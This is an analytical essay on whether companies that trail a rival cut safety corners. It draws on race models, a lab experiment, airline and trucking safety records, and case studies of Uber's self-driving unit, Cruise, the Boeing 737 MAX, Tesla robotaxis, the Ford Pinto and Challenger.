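Who bears the harm may matter most. In the simplified version of Stafford and colleagues' model, suppose that the laggard's own loss from a disaster is h instead of 1. Deploying now is the better choice if pe > d(h − e). If h is no larger than e, an accident is no worse for the laggard than losing, so its best choice is to gamble on even the smallest chance of winning. The reassuring result that laggards far behind will wait then no longer holds. Like the football team, they have nothing to lose by gambling, but their gamble may also hurt other people.

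ATG's leaders may have been close to that position. They feared for the division's survival, and a failed demonstration could have been about as bad for their own jobs as a serious crash. For Uber as a whole, a fatal crash was much worse than a failed demonstration, and it was worst of all for the person killed. Models that treat a company as a single player leave out this difference, so they will underestimate the risks that a threatened division is willing to take.

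All the models that include accidents assume that safety slows developers down in some way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that people often see safety and capability as substitutes in AI development, and call the time and computing power that safety requires an "alignment tax". The assumption fits ATG's second operators well, since they could have run other cars, but not its unwatched videos, which supervisors could have checked without delaying anything.

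When a prize can't be shared, losing is worse and taking risks is more attractive, but managers can be wrong about how much they stand to lose. The rival that Kalanick feared later became Uber's partner. If Uber's leaders had expected that, their enmity would have been lower and, under the models, they would have had less reason to take risks.

Real competitors also watch each other and respond. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants considered their opponent's previous choice as well as their own position, so one player's shortcut could lead the other to take one even if the gap between them had not changed.

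## How people and firms behave when they trail: experiments and accident records

Formal models assume that a trailing developer works out whether a gamble is worth taking, but real people and companies may be less calculating. The evidence on how they behave comes from a laboratory race, sport, and the accident records of airlines and trucking firms that entered established industries.

### A race for £2

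Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company racing a competitor towards "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half, and then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan around a known last round.

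The player who had gone further by the end of the race won 100 points, worth £2, or half that for a tie. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the other player chose. But it raised the chance of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. Their chance of one was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

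In the group with a 90 per cent maximum risk, a player facing a cautious opponent would have scored more on average by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would tie with 59 points each. A player who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would win 121.6 points but have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, an average of about 12. Participants still chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

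Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. They expected less Unsafe play under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one, but the rate was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In the 10 per cent group, which they added later, the rate of Unsafe play was 64 per cent.

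In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Being one more step behind was associated with an increase in the chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent. The association was only just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and it was not significant otherwise (p = 0.113).

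The pattern also depended on the player's own previous choice. After a player chose Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely than those who trailed to choose it again. Simpler analyses that looked for a single effect of position across all situations found no tendency for trailing players to choose Unsafe more.

The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time had about a 65 per cent chance of choosing it if the opponent had just done so. The effect was statistically significant in every version of the main analysis that included it, but narrowly missed significance in a different model that allowed for differences between pairs (p = 0.057). Participants seem to have reacted at least as much to an opponent's unsafe choice as to the size of the gap.

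The experiment may understate the effect of being behind, because players who favour Unsafe tend to end up in front. Adjusting for players' first moves should remove part of this bias, and doing so increased the estimated effect. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would be a much better test.

However, the rules also made Unsafe less risky for a player who was losing. A player certain to lose faced no setback and still earned the extra 1.4 points a round. A trailing developer of self-driving cars has no such protection. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful with a stranger's life than with their own £2, or less careful because someone else would bear the harm.

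### Bold or rigid

Companies may react differently from individuals. Cyert and March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company judges its results against a target based on its own past and on comparable companies. When results fall short, managers search for a remedy and become more willing to change how the company works. March and Shapira added in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992) that the response depends on what managers focus on. Those who focus on a target they have missed take more risk the further they fall below it, while those who focus on survival become more cautious as the company nears collapse.

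Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described almost the opposite reaction in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that a threatened organisation takes in less information, concentrates decisions at the top and falls back on familiar routines.

The two theories conflict less about safety than they seem to. A bold organisation may drop a safeguard to move faster, while a rigid one may keep its established checks but ignore warnings from subordinates or save money on maintenance. ATG showed signs of both. It broke with an established routine when it replaced two operators with one, which fits aspiration theory. The executives who left Robbie Miller's email unanswered behaved more like the managers Staw and colleagues describe. Almost any failure will fit one theory or the other, so a single accident is a poor test of them.

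Sport provides cleaner evidence because everyone can see who is behind. Weightlifters have to announce in advance how much they will try to lift, and they are more likely to fail at heavier weights, so Genakos and Pagliero (2012) could measure risk-taking separately from success in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. Lifters just behind the leaders took more risk. According to an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking increased from first place to sixth, and lifters towards the bottom of the ranking returned to safer weights.

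This fits March and Shapira's theory reasonably well if lifters near the bottom are mainly trying to avoid a humiliating result. It also fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard gambles only if it has a real chance of winning. A World Economic Forum essay on this research (2017) suggests that a drug company lagging in a patent race may start exploring riskier projects. That is only an analogy, and a lifter who fails usually harms nobody else.

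*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. The results did not support the theoretical prediction that teams behind in the final stage will take more risk because they have nothing to lose.

### New airlines after deregulation

Accident records cover situations with higher stakes than experiments, but they don't show which companies felt they were behind. The best records of late entrants come from American airlines. In 1978 the United States removed most controls on fares and routes but kept its safety rules, and dozens of new airlines entered a market that a few large ones had dominated.

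*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the early studies of how safe the new airlines were. Two later sources cover the 1990s. *Aviation Safety* (1996) is by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, and *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999) is by Savage. In the table, "incidents" are less serious events, such as an engine malfunction.

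| Study | Period and airlines | Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86; 19 new | Passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85; 25 new, 20 established | All accidents | No significant difference | No significant difference |
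| Evans | 1970s and 1980s; 105 in all | All accidents, other things equal | About half the established rate | – |
| GAO | 1990–94; 79 new, 203 established | All accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GAO | Same airlines | Incidents per 100,000 departures | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Savage | 1991–95; 14 new, 14 established | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.6 | 5.1 |

Barnett and Higgins found that passengers on the new airlines were about 14 times as likely to die as those on established airlines. Rose points out that only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, each from a single fatal accident. Because chance has a large effect on a count of three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the measured rate to three times as high. Even at the low end, the new airlines would be nearly three times as dangerous, if we treat the established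 airlines' rate as exact.

The early studies conflict mainly because they counted different things. New airlines looked worse on fatal accidents but not on all accidents. The official definition of an accident covers everything from a crash that kills everyone aboard to turbulence that breaks one passenger's leg. Many of the milder events have little to do with how well an airline trains its pilots, so including them can hide a real difference. Oster and Zorn found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents caused by pilot error per million departures, compared with 0.16 at the largest established airlines. Rose's own research also linked experience to fewer fatal accidents and incidents, but only weakly to total accidents.

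Finding no significant difference is also only weak evidence that none exists. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, notes that the new airlines in Kanafani and Keeler's study had a higher average accident rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Four years of data on 25 airlines could easily be too little to detect a moderate difference. But Kanafani and Keeler found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance, which counts against the idea that they were skimping.

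Researchers also disagreed about which airlines were new. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as new, although it had flown within Texas before deregulation, but counted Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California, as established. They also counted Braniff and Continental as new after their bankruptcies. These choices matter because one airline with a high accident rate can change the average for its whole group. Studies of fatal accidents counted World Airways (which Rose calls World Airlines) as an entrant because it was new to scheduled interstate flights, although it had long flown charters. It had two accidents and a fatal accident rate of 51 per million departures in 1981–85.

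GAO used a simpler rule, treating an airline as new for its first five years, but its accident figures still rest on small numbers. The new airlines had 13 accidents, compared with about eight expected at the established airlines' rate. If the underlying rates were the same, chance would produce 13 or more about one time in 18. The gap was much wider among airlines flying large aircraft (1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures against 0.30), but the higher rate is based on only about four accidents at three airlines. New commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft, had almost the same accident rate as established ones.

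The incident rates are more reliable because they are based on 176 incidents at new airlines and 2,703 at established ones. The new airlines' rate was 52 per cent higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But about half the new airlines had no incidents, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

New airlines also seem to have broken more rules. The FAA, the aviation regulator, started about eight times as many enforcement actions per departure against new large airlines as against established ones. It inspected the new airlines about three times as often, which could account for part of the gap, but they still faced about two and a half times as many actions per inspection.

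### Growth, not just inexperience

GAO found that new airlines' incident rates rose after their first year before they fell. Inexperience alone doesn't explain this, because it should have made the first year the worst. New commuter airlines started with about the same incident rate as established ones, reached twice that rate in their third year and then improved. At new large airlines, the rate more than tripled between the first and second years. The yearly groups were small, and only 7 of 18 large airlines had any incidents in their second year, so the exact peaks may not mean much.

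FAA officials suggested that the airlines' fleets had grown faster than their ability to train staff and maintain aircraft. ValuJet fits this description. It began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. FAA inspectors found 35 violations in October 1994 and 58 in September 1995. In May 1996 a ValuJet flight crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard.

This is probably the part of the airline record most relevant to ATG, whose workforce also grew very quickly. Rapid growth can make an organisation less safe even if nobody decides to drop a safeguard, because supervisors have more people to watch and new staff have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. The effect on safety could be the same whether a company grows fast because demand is high, as an airline with low fares may, or because its managers think they have to in order to catch a rival.

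### New trucking firms

The United States loosened its control of trucking in 1980, and thousands of small firms entered the industry. The Volpe Center's *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), written for the federal truck safety regulator, summarizes four studies of their records. In the first, Corsi and Fanara used federal safety reviews from 1986 to 1988 to compare firms by date of entry.

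| Date of entry | Crashes per million miles | Firms with an effective system to control drivers' hours | Firms with a driver safety training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1980 | 0.55 | 37% | 34% |
| July 1980 to December 1984 | 0.62 | 35% | 32% |
| January 1985 or later | 0.81 | 17% | 17% |

The newest firms' crash rate was 47 per cent higher than the oldest firms'. Corsi and Fanara saw this as a safety learning curve, in which firms become safer with experience. But they compared different firms at about the same time instead of following each firm as it aged. If careless firms tend to go out of business, older firms will have lower crash rates on average even if none of them has become safer. The same problem affects the airline comparisons, since most of Barnett and Higgins's 19 new airlines had closed by the time Rose wrote.

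Later studies only partly confirmed the learning curve. In a 1995 study, crash rates fell as firms aged, from 0.51 per million miles in the first year to 0.41 after ten years. Volpe Center researchers later found that the data included only preventable crashes and that the official definition of a crash had changed partway through. When they repeated the study in 1998 with corrected data, the oldest firms usually had the lowest crash rates, but rates did not fall steadily with age.

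Violations of safety rules did decline steadily as firms aged. Firms in their first two years had 9.8 serious violations of driver rules per 1,000 drivers, compared with 2.1 at firms more than ten years old. As with the airlines' incidents, violations were probably common enough to reveal a pattern that crashes were too rare to show. Violations also depend more directly on a firm's conduct than crashes do, since a careful driver can still be hit by a careless one.

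A fourth study, in 2000, used a scoring system that combined data from several sources. About 48 per cent of new firms had crash scores in the system's deficient range, compared with 24 per cent of experienced firms. However, the system could score only firms with enough data on record. New firms that had already had trouble were more likely to have enough data, so the study may exaggerate the gap.

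Consistent with Corsi and Fanara's original study, Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2017) found in *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program* that firms that had entered before the regulator introduced a safety programme for newcomers were significantly safer than new entrants. But preliminary federal data, reported in FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*, suggest that firms that entered in 2018 became less safe after entering.

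### Being new and being behind

None of these comparisons tests the catch-up claim directly. A new airline had to win customers, but it could buy the same aircraft as its rivals and hire pilots who already knew how to fly them, so it had no technological gap to close before it could do business. Most new trucking firms were not trying to overtake anyone in particular. Some did not know which rules applied to them, and breaking a rule out of ignorance is not cutting corners. When Volpe Center researchers surveyed newly registered firms, many builders, manufacturers and shops that ran their own trucks said they did not think of themselves as trucking companies.

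These records therefore support the view that newcomers are somewhat less safe, which would apply to ATG whether or not it was in a hurry. In the larger samples, new firms had around 50 per cent more crashes or incidents, and much bigger differences appeared mainly where there were very few accidents. So if ATG took many times more risk than other developers, newness alone would probably not explain it. But self-driving cars were new to everyone, and inexperience may matter more when there are no established methods to copy.

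A better test would be whether, among companies of the same age, those falling behind their rivals had more accidents. Research on airline finances comes closer to this, because companies that trail commercially often earn less.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) was associated with about 5 per cent fewer accidents the following year and over 15 per cent fewer fatal ones. Evans found a similar link for all accidents among nearly 100 airlines. Golbe's earlier study found no significant link, but it covered only 11 of the largest airlines over two four-year periods.

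The link seems to exist mainly at small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in Rose's sample, the same rise in margin was associated with about 20 per cent fewer incidents, while the very largest airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily or draw on reserves in bad years, and that the FAA may watch them more closely.

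The effect of financial pressure on accidents is modest, even if it is real. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, called the support for the financial pressure argument "very slim" after a conference where Rose presented an early version of the work. Savage notes that three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, profitable airlines could replace their fleets sooner with safer jets, so the link between profits and safety may reflect better aircraft more than cutting corners.

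Pilots gave more direct evidence of cutting corners. In a 1986 survey by their union, 10 per cent said their airline frequently pressured them to fly without required equipment, and another 40 per cent said it sometimes did. Pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to complain about training and maintenance. Savage acknowledges that the union was not neutral, but a general dislike of deregulation would not explain why complaints were more common at those airlines.

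The early 1980s were some of the safest years on record for airlines, although many were close to bankruptcy, which is puzzling if struggling airlines were cutting corners. Savage thinks they may have been lucky, or may still have been benefiting from earlier spending. An airline that trained its pilots well and looked after its aircraft in good years can economise for a while before accidents increase. Uber's ATG was only three years old when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, so it had little past investment in safety to draw on.

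Low profits are an imperfect measure of being behind, since every airline may lose money in a recession. A measure closer to Cyert and March's theory would compare each airline's profits with its managers' target. Even then, the airlines furthest behind might not cut the most corners. A manager just short of the target might make up the difference by postponing some maintenance, while one far short of it could not.

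## Other catch-up programmes: Cruise, the Boeing 737 MAX and cases that point the other way

Accident statistics can show that new firms have worse safety records, but not why a manager dropped a particular safeguard. Investigators and courts can sometimes find out, because they can make a company hand over its emails and minutes. Four questions matter for each case: whether the organisation was behind a rival, whether there is evidence that this put it under pressure, whether it dropped a safeguard because of that pressure, and whether investigators, rather than journalists or later writers, made that connection. For Uber, the answer is clearly yes only to the first two.

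### Cruise and the race for San Francisco

Cruise started in 2013, four years after Google's self-driving project, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. Its technology was probably behind Waymo's. Waymo had run driverless taxis around Phoenix since 2020, and in May 2024 a consultant told the New York Times that Cruise would need at least three to five years to catch up (republished in The Star, 2024). By then, however, Cruise had kept its cars off the road for months.

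In San Francisco, Cruise was arguably ahead of Waymo. It began a driverless service there in September 2021 and started charging for rides in June 2022, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city date from late 2022, according to the New York Times report.

Cruise's leaders wanted to move fast. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in early 2022, and Cruise then opened services in Phoenix and Austin in 90 days. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) reports an internal target of ten cities by the end of 2023. Vogt was also pushing for a billion dollars of revenue in 2025. Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* suggests that pressure to meet such goals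 may have contributed to Cruise's mistakes.

Press reports suggest that the software was not ready for this expansion. Michigan Public (2023) cites a report by The Intercept, based on internal documents, that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children. It also cites the New York Times' finding that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. The intervention rate is hard to interpret without an equivalent figure for Waymo, and needing remote help with a blocked lane is less serious than needing a last-second swerve.

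Insiders blamed a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety, according to The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). They said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller rival Lyft, which sounds more like a company that expected to win than one that feared it was losing. Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president after the crash, recalled that Cruise had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not".

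The Cruise case therefore supports the claim that racing encourages risk more than the claim that being behind does. Cruise also resembles the winners in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who chose Unsafe more often than the losers. It was also under financial pressure, since it lost $3.48 billion in 2023 and would have needed revenue soon even without a rival.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

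At 9:29 that evening, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco junction against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to move the car out of traffic.

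A safety driver who had just seen someone go under the car would very probably have kept it still. But it is hard to blame the lack of a driver on Cruise's position in the race, because Waymo had removed its safety drivers too. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that both companies had dropped safety drivers and wanted to expand, while San Francisco's transport officials were asking the state to slow them down.

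Cruise's account of the crash to regulators did the company more damage than the crash itself. Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. At 12:16 a.m. on 3 October, Cruise's press staff drafted a statement saying the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, which they believed at the time. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved again. Staff had the full video by 6:28 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

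At those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video. They discussed the dragging with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, but did not mention it at the other three meetings, where poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise kept giving journalists the incomplete story into the afternoon, and its first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not receive the full video for another ten days. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

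Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which makes a cover-up less likely. But there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. The law firm was investigating its own clients and did not interview any regulators. The Justice Department took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

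Quinn Emanuel's explanation of why executives handled the crash so badly comes closest to suggesting a link with competition. Early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision while Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco. Executives became fixated on correcting this, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". A company that depended less on expanding might have paid more attention to what regulators needed to know, but any company would want to correct a false accusation. Quinn Emanuel also excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations from its review, so we can't tell from the review whether the race had made them more dangerous.

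Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what it lost in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. It eventually paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, in addition to the criminal fine.

Losing the permit and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more. It stopped operating nationwide, pushed out nine executives and laid off a quarter of its staff. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and GM cut a billion dollars from Cruise's 2024 budget. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition. GM then absorbed what was left of Cruise.

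### The 737 MAX: an incumbent behind on one product

Boeing was an established manufacturer, not a late entrant. It had been making the 737 since the 1960s, and in 2010 it and Airbus dominated the market for large airliners. That December, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its 737 competitor with new engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing was slow to see the threat. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees it was hard to find a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

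That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing changed its plans because of this competition. By July, American had ordered 260 Airbus aircraft but also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, and in August Boeing launched the new version as the 737 MAX. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

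The new engines were larger and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing else was wrong.

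This happened twice. On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

### Avoiding the simulator

The best evidence that competition affected safety at Boeing concerns pilot training. Airlines dislike simulator training because it is expensive and takes pilots away from flying, so Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee's staff that this was a "design objective".

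Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, Southwest could have claimed between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The discount on each aircraft was about 7 to 8 per cent of the $12–15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing made on it. The total discount would have been large, but far less than the nearly $19 billion the crashes had cost Boeing by January 2020.

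Several decisions served the training goal at the expense of safety. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which gives pilots a calculated speed to compare with the measured one. Boeing already used it on the larger 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. No other case here comes closer to a documented example of a company rejecting a safeguard for a competitive reason.

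The same year, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the change. The committee's staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the change with the request.

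Boeing had evidence that pilots might struggle if MCAS activated unexpectedly. In a simulator test of that situation in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines about the test, though Boeing had no legal duty to do so. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one foreign airline out of simulator training.

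Schedule pressure is also well documented. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money, and considered cutting 8,000 hours of simulator work. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

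### How much of this was Airbus's doing?

The committee's staff found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, and wrote that the resulting efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule put the public at risk in several instances. The staff all worked for the Democratic majority and often wrote like prosecutors. But they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

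The House committee's staff also described causes unrelated to Airbus's new aircraft. Many current and former employees traced the trouble to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, which they said gave accountants more influence over engineers. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. It could have afforded the 2,000 hours of testing it cut, so the cut looks more like a choice than something Airbus forced on it.

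Boeing launched the 787 before Airbus had a direct competitor, but regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery incidents. The NTSB found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as the committee later found with the MAX. Boeing evidently did not need to be behind to make such mistakes. The 787 was badly over budget, though, so Boeing was under a different kind of pressure, and the battery incidents killed nobody.

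Not every flaw in the MAX can be traced to the race either. The decision to have MCAS rely on one sensor was probably the most dangerous, but the committee's findings do not show that Boeing made it to save time. The chief project engineer said he did not know about the single sensor when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS, which suggests poor management as much as haste. Airlines would also have wanted cheap training whether or not Airbus had a new engine.

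Even so, the MAX supports the catch-up claim more strongly than the other cases here. Boeing's managers reversed their plans because a customer was leaving for a rival, and chose a cheaper design whose appeal depended partly on cheap training. They then turned down at least one safety feature to protect that appeal. But it does not show that late entrants are especially dangerous, because Boeing had half a century of experience with the 737 and a regulator that trusted it enough to let its employees do much of the certification work.

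### Tesla's robotaxis, an unfinished case

Tesla is now the most prominent company trying to catch up with Waymo. When Vogt resigned in November 2023, Fortune (2023) suggested that Waymo might become the only robotaxi company left in the United States. Tesla was then years behind Waymo, but it still required a customer in the driver's seat to supervise its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) at all times, perhaps out of caution or because it recognised that the software needed supervision.

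Tesla launched its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, as Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes. In 2026 it began offering rides in the Cybercab, which it had designed as a robotaxi. NHTSA soon opened an investigation, which the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported on 4 September, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)’s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*. Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) argues that Tesla was evading the rules, but opening an investigation does not establish that.

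The Cybercab had been in eight crashes within two months of its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Judging whether that is a high rate requires knowing the distance driven. The count also depends on what qualifies as a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a report to NHTSA from Dallas in September 2026, in which a Tesla drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

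Reports to NHTSA also give some idea of how much human help the cars still need. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla filed four more crash reports in July 2026, one of which counted as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found five interventions by remote operators in the latest reports and argued that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim that the cars drive themselves. However, remote staff are a safeguard as well as a sign of weakness, and Cruise also relied on them.

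Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, also calculates that crashes have increased faster than miles driven, both for robotaxis and for customers' cars using FSD. In the first nine months of 2026, FSD crashes in which airbags went off rose by 160 per cent on highways, to 536, and by 186 per cent on other roads, to 414. This may be partly because city driving, which is harder, rose from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD miles in about a year.

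This shift cannot explain the increase on highways, because their share of the miles fell from 64 to 58 per cent. Total FSD mileage would have had to grow roughly 2.9-fold (2.6 × 64 ÷ 58) for the highway crash rate to stay the same. But a human supervises these cars, so their crashes are only indirect evidence about the robotaxis.

Tesla says its software is much safer than human drivers, with about nine times fewer major collisions. Motorhead objects that Tesla's methods understate crashes. Even if Tesla is right, a comparison based on supervised cars measures the software and the human together, while a robotaxi has to drive without the human.

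Tesla is behind Waymo, which had driverless taxis on the road five years earlier, but there is no equivalent of the Uber trial exhibits or Boeing's minutes to show how being behind affected its decisions. Taking the observer out of the car doesn't by itself show that Tesla cut corners, because a robotaxi company has to do it eventually and Waymo did it too. Doing it before the software was ready would be corner-cutting, and NHTSA's investigation may help to show whether Tesla did.

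### Cases that limit the claim

The Ford Pinto is perhaps the most famous story of a company putting speed and money ahead of lives. Ford was losing customers to small imports such as the Volkswagen Beetle. It developed the Pinto in about 25 months instead of the usual 43, according to *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 article by Mark Dowie in Mother Jones. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Dowie reported that Ford knew this from its own crash tests but decided against an $11 improvement because paying for deaths and injuries would be cheaper.

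Later scholars have disputed much of this. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out that the notorious cost calculation concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered American cars in general. Ford had prepared it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule, using the regulator's own figure for the value of a life. Other small cars also had their tanks behind the axle. The Pinto's overall death rate was similar to theirs, although it did worse on fires after rear-end collisions.

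The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999) that nobody at Ford had knowingly decided to sell an unsafe car. In their account, engineers followed the norms of an industry that paid little attention to such fires. Ford may have been in a hurry because of the imports, but the rest of the industry made the same design choice without being in Ford's position. The Pinto is also a reason for caution about the other cases, because people can keep believing a story about greed and haste for decades after researchers have found serious problems with it.

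When the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA was under schedule pressure but was not trying to catch up with a rival. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying below 53°F because the cold could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle took off at 36°F, and all seven people aboard died.

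The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that relying on the shuttle for most American launches had created relentless pressure to fly more often. The main pressure came from NASA's own promises, although Europe's Ariane rocket was also competing for commercial satellites by then. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had gradually come to treat damaged seals as acceptable after seeing them on earlier flights that returned safely, and that they had not knowingly broken the rules. The same thing could happen at a company that was in first place or had no competitors.

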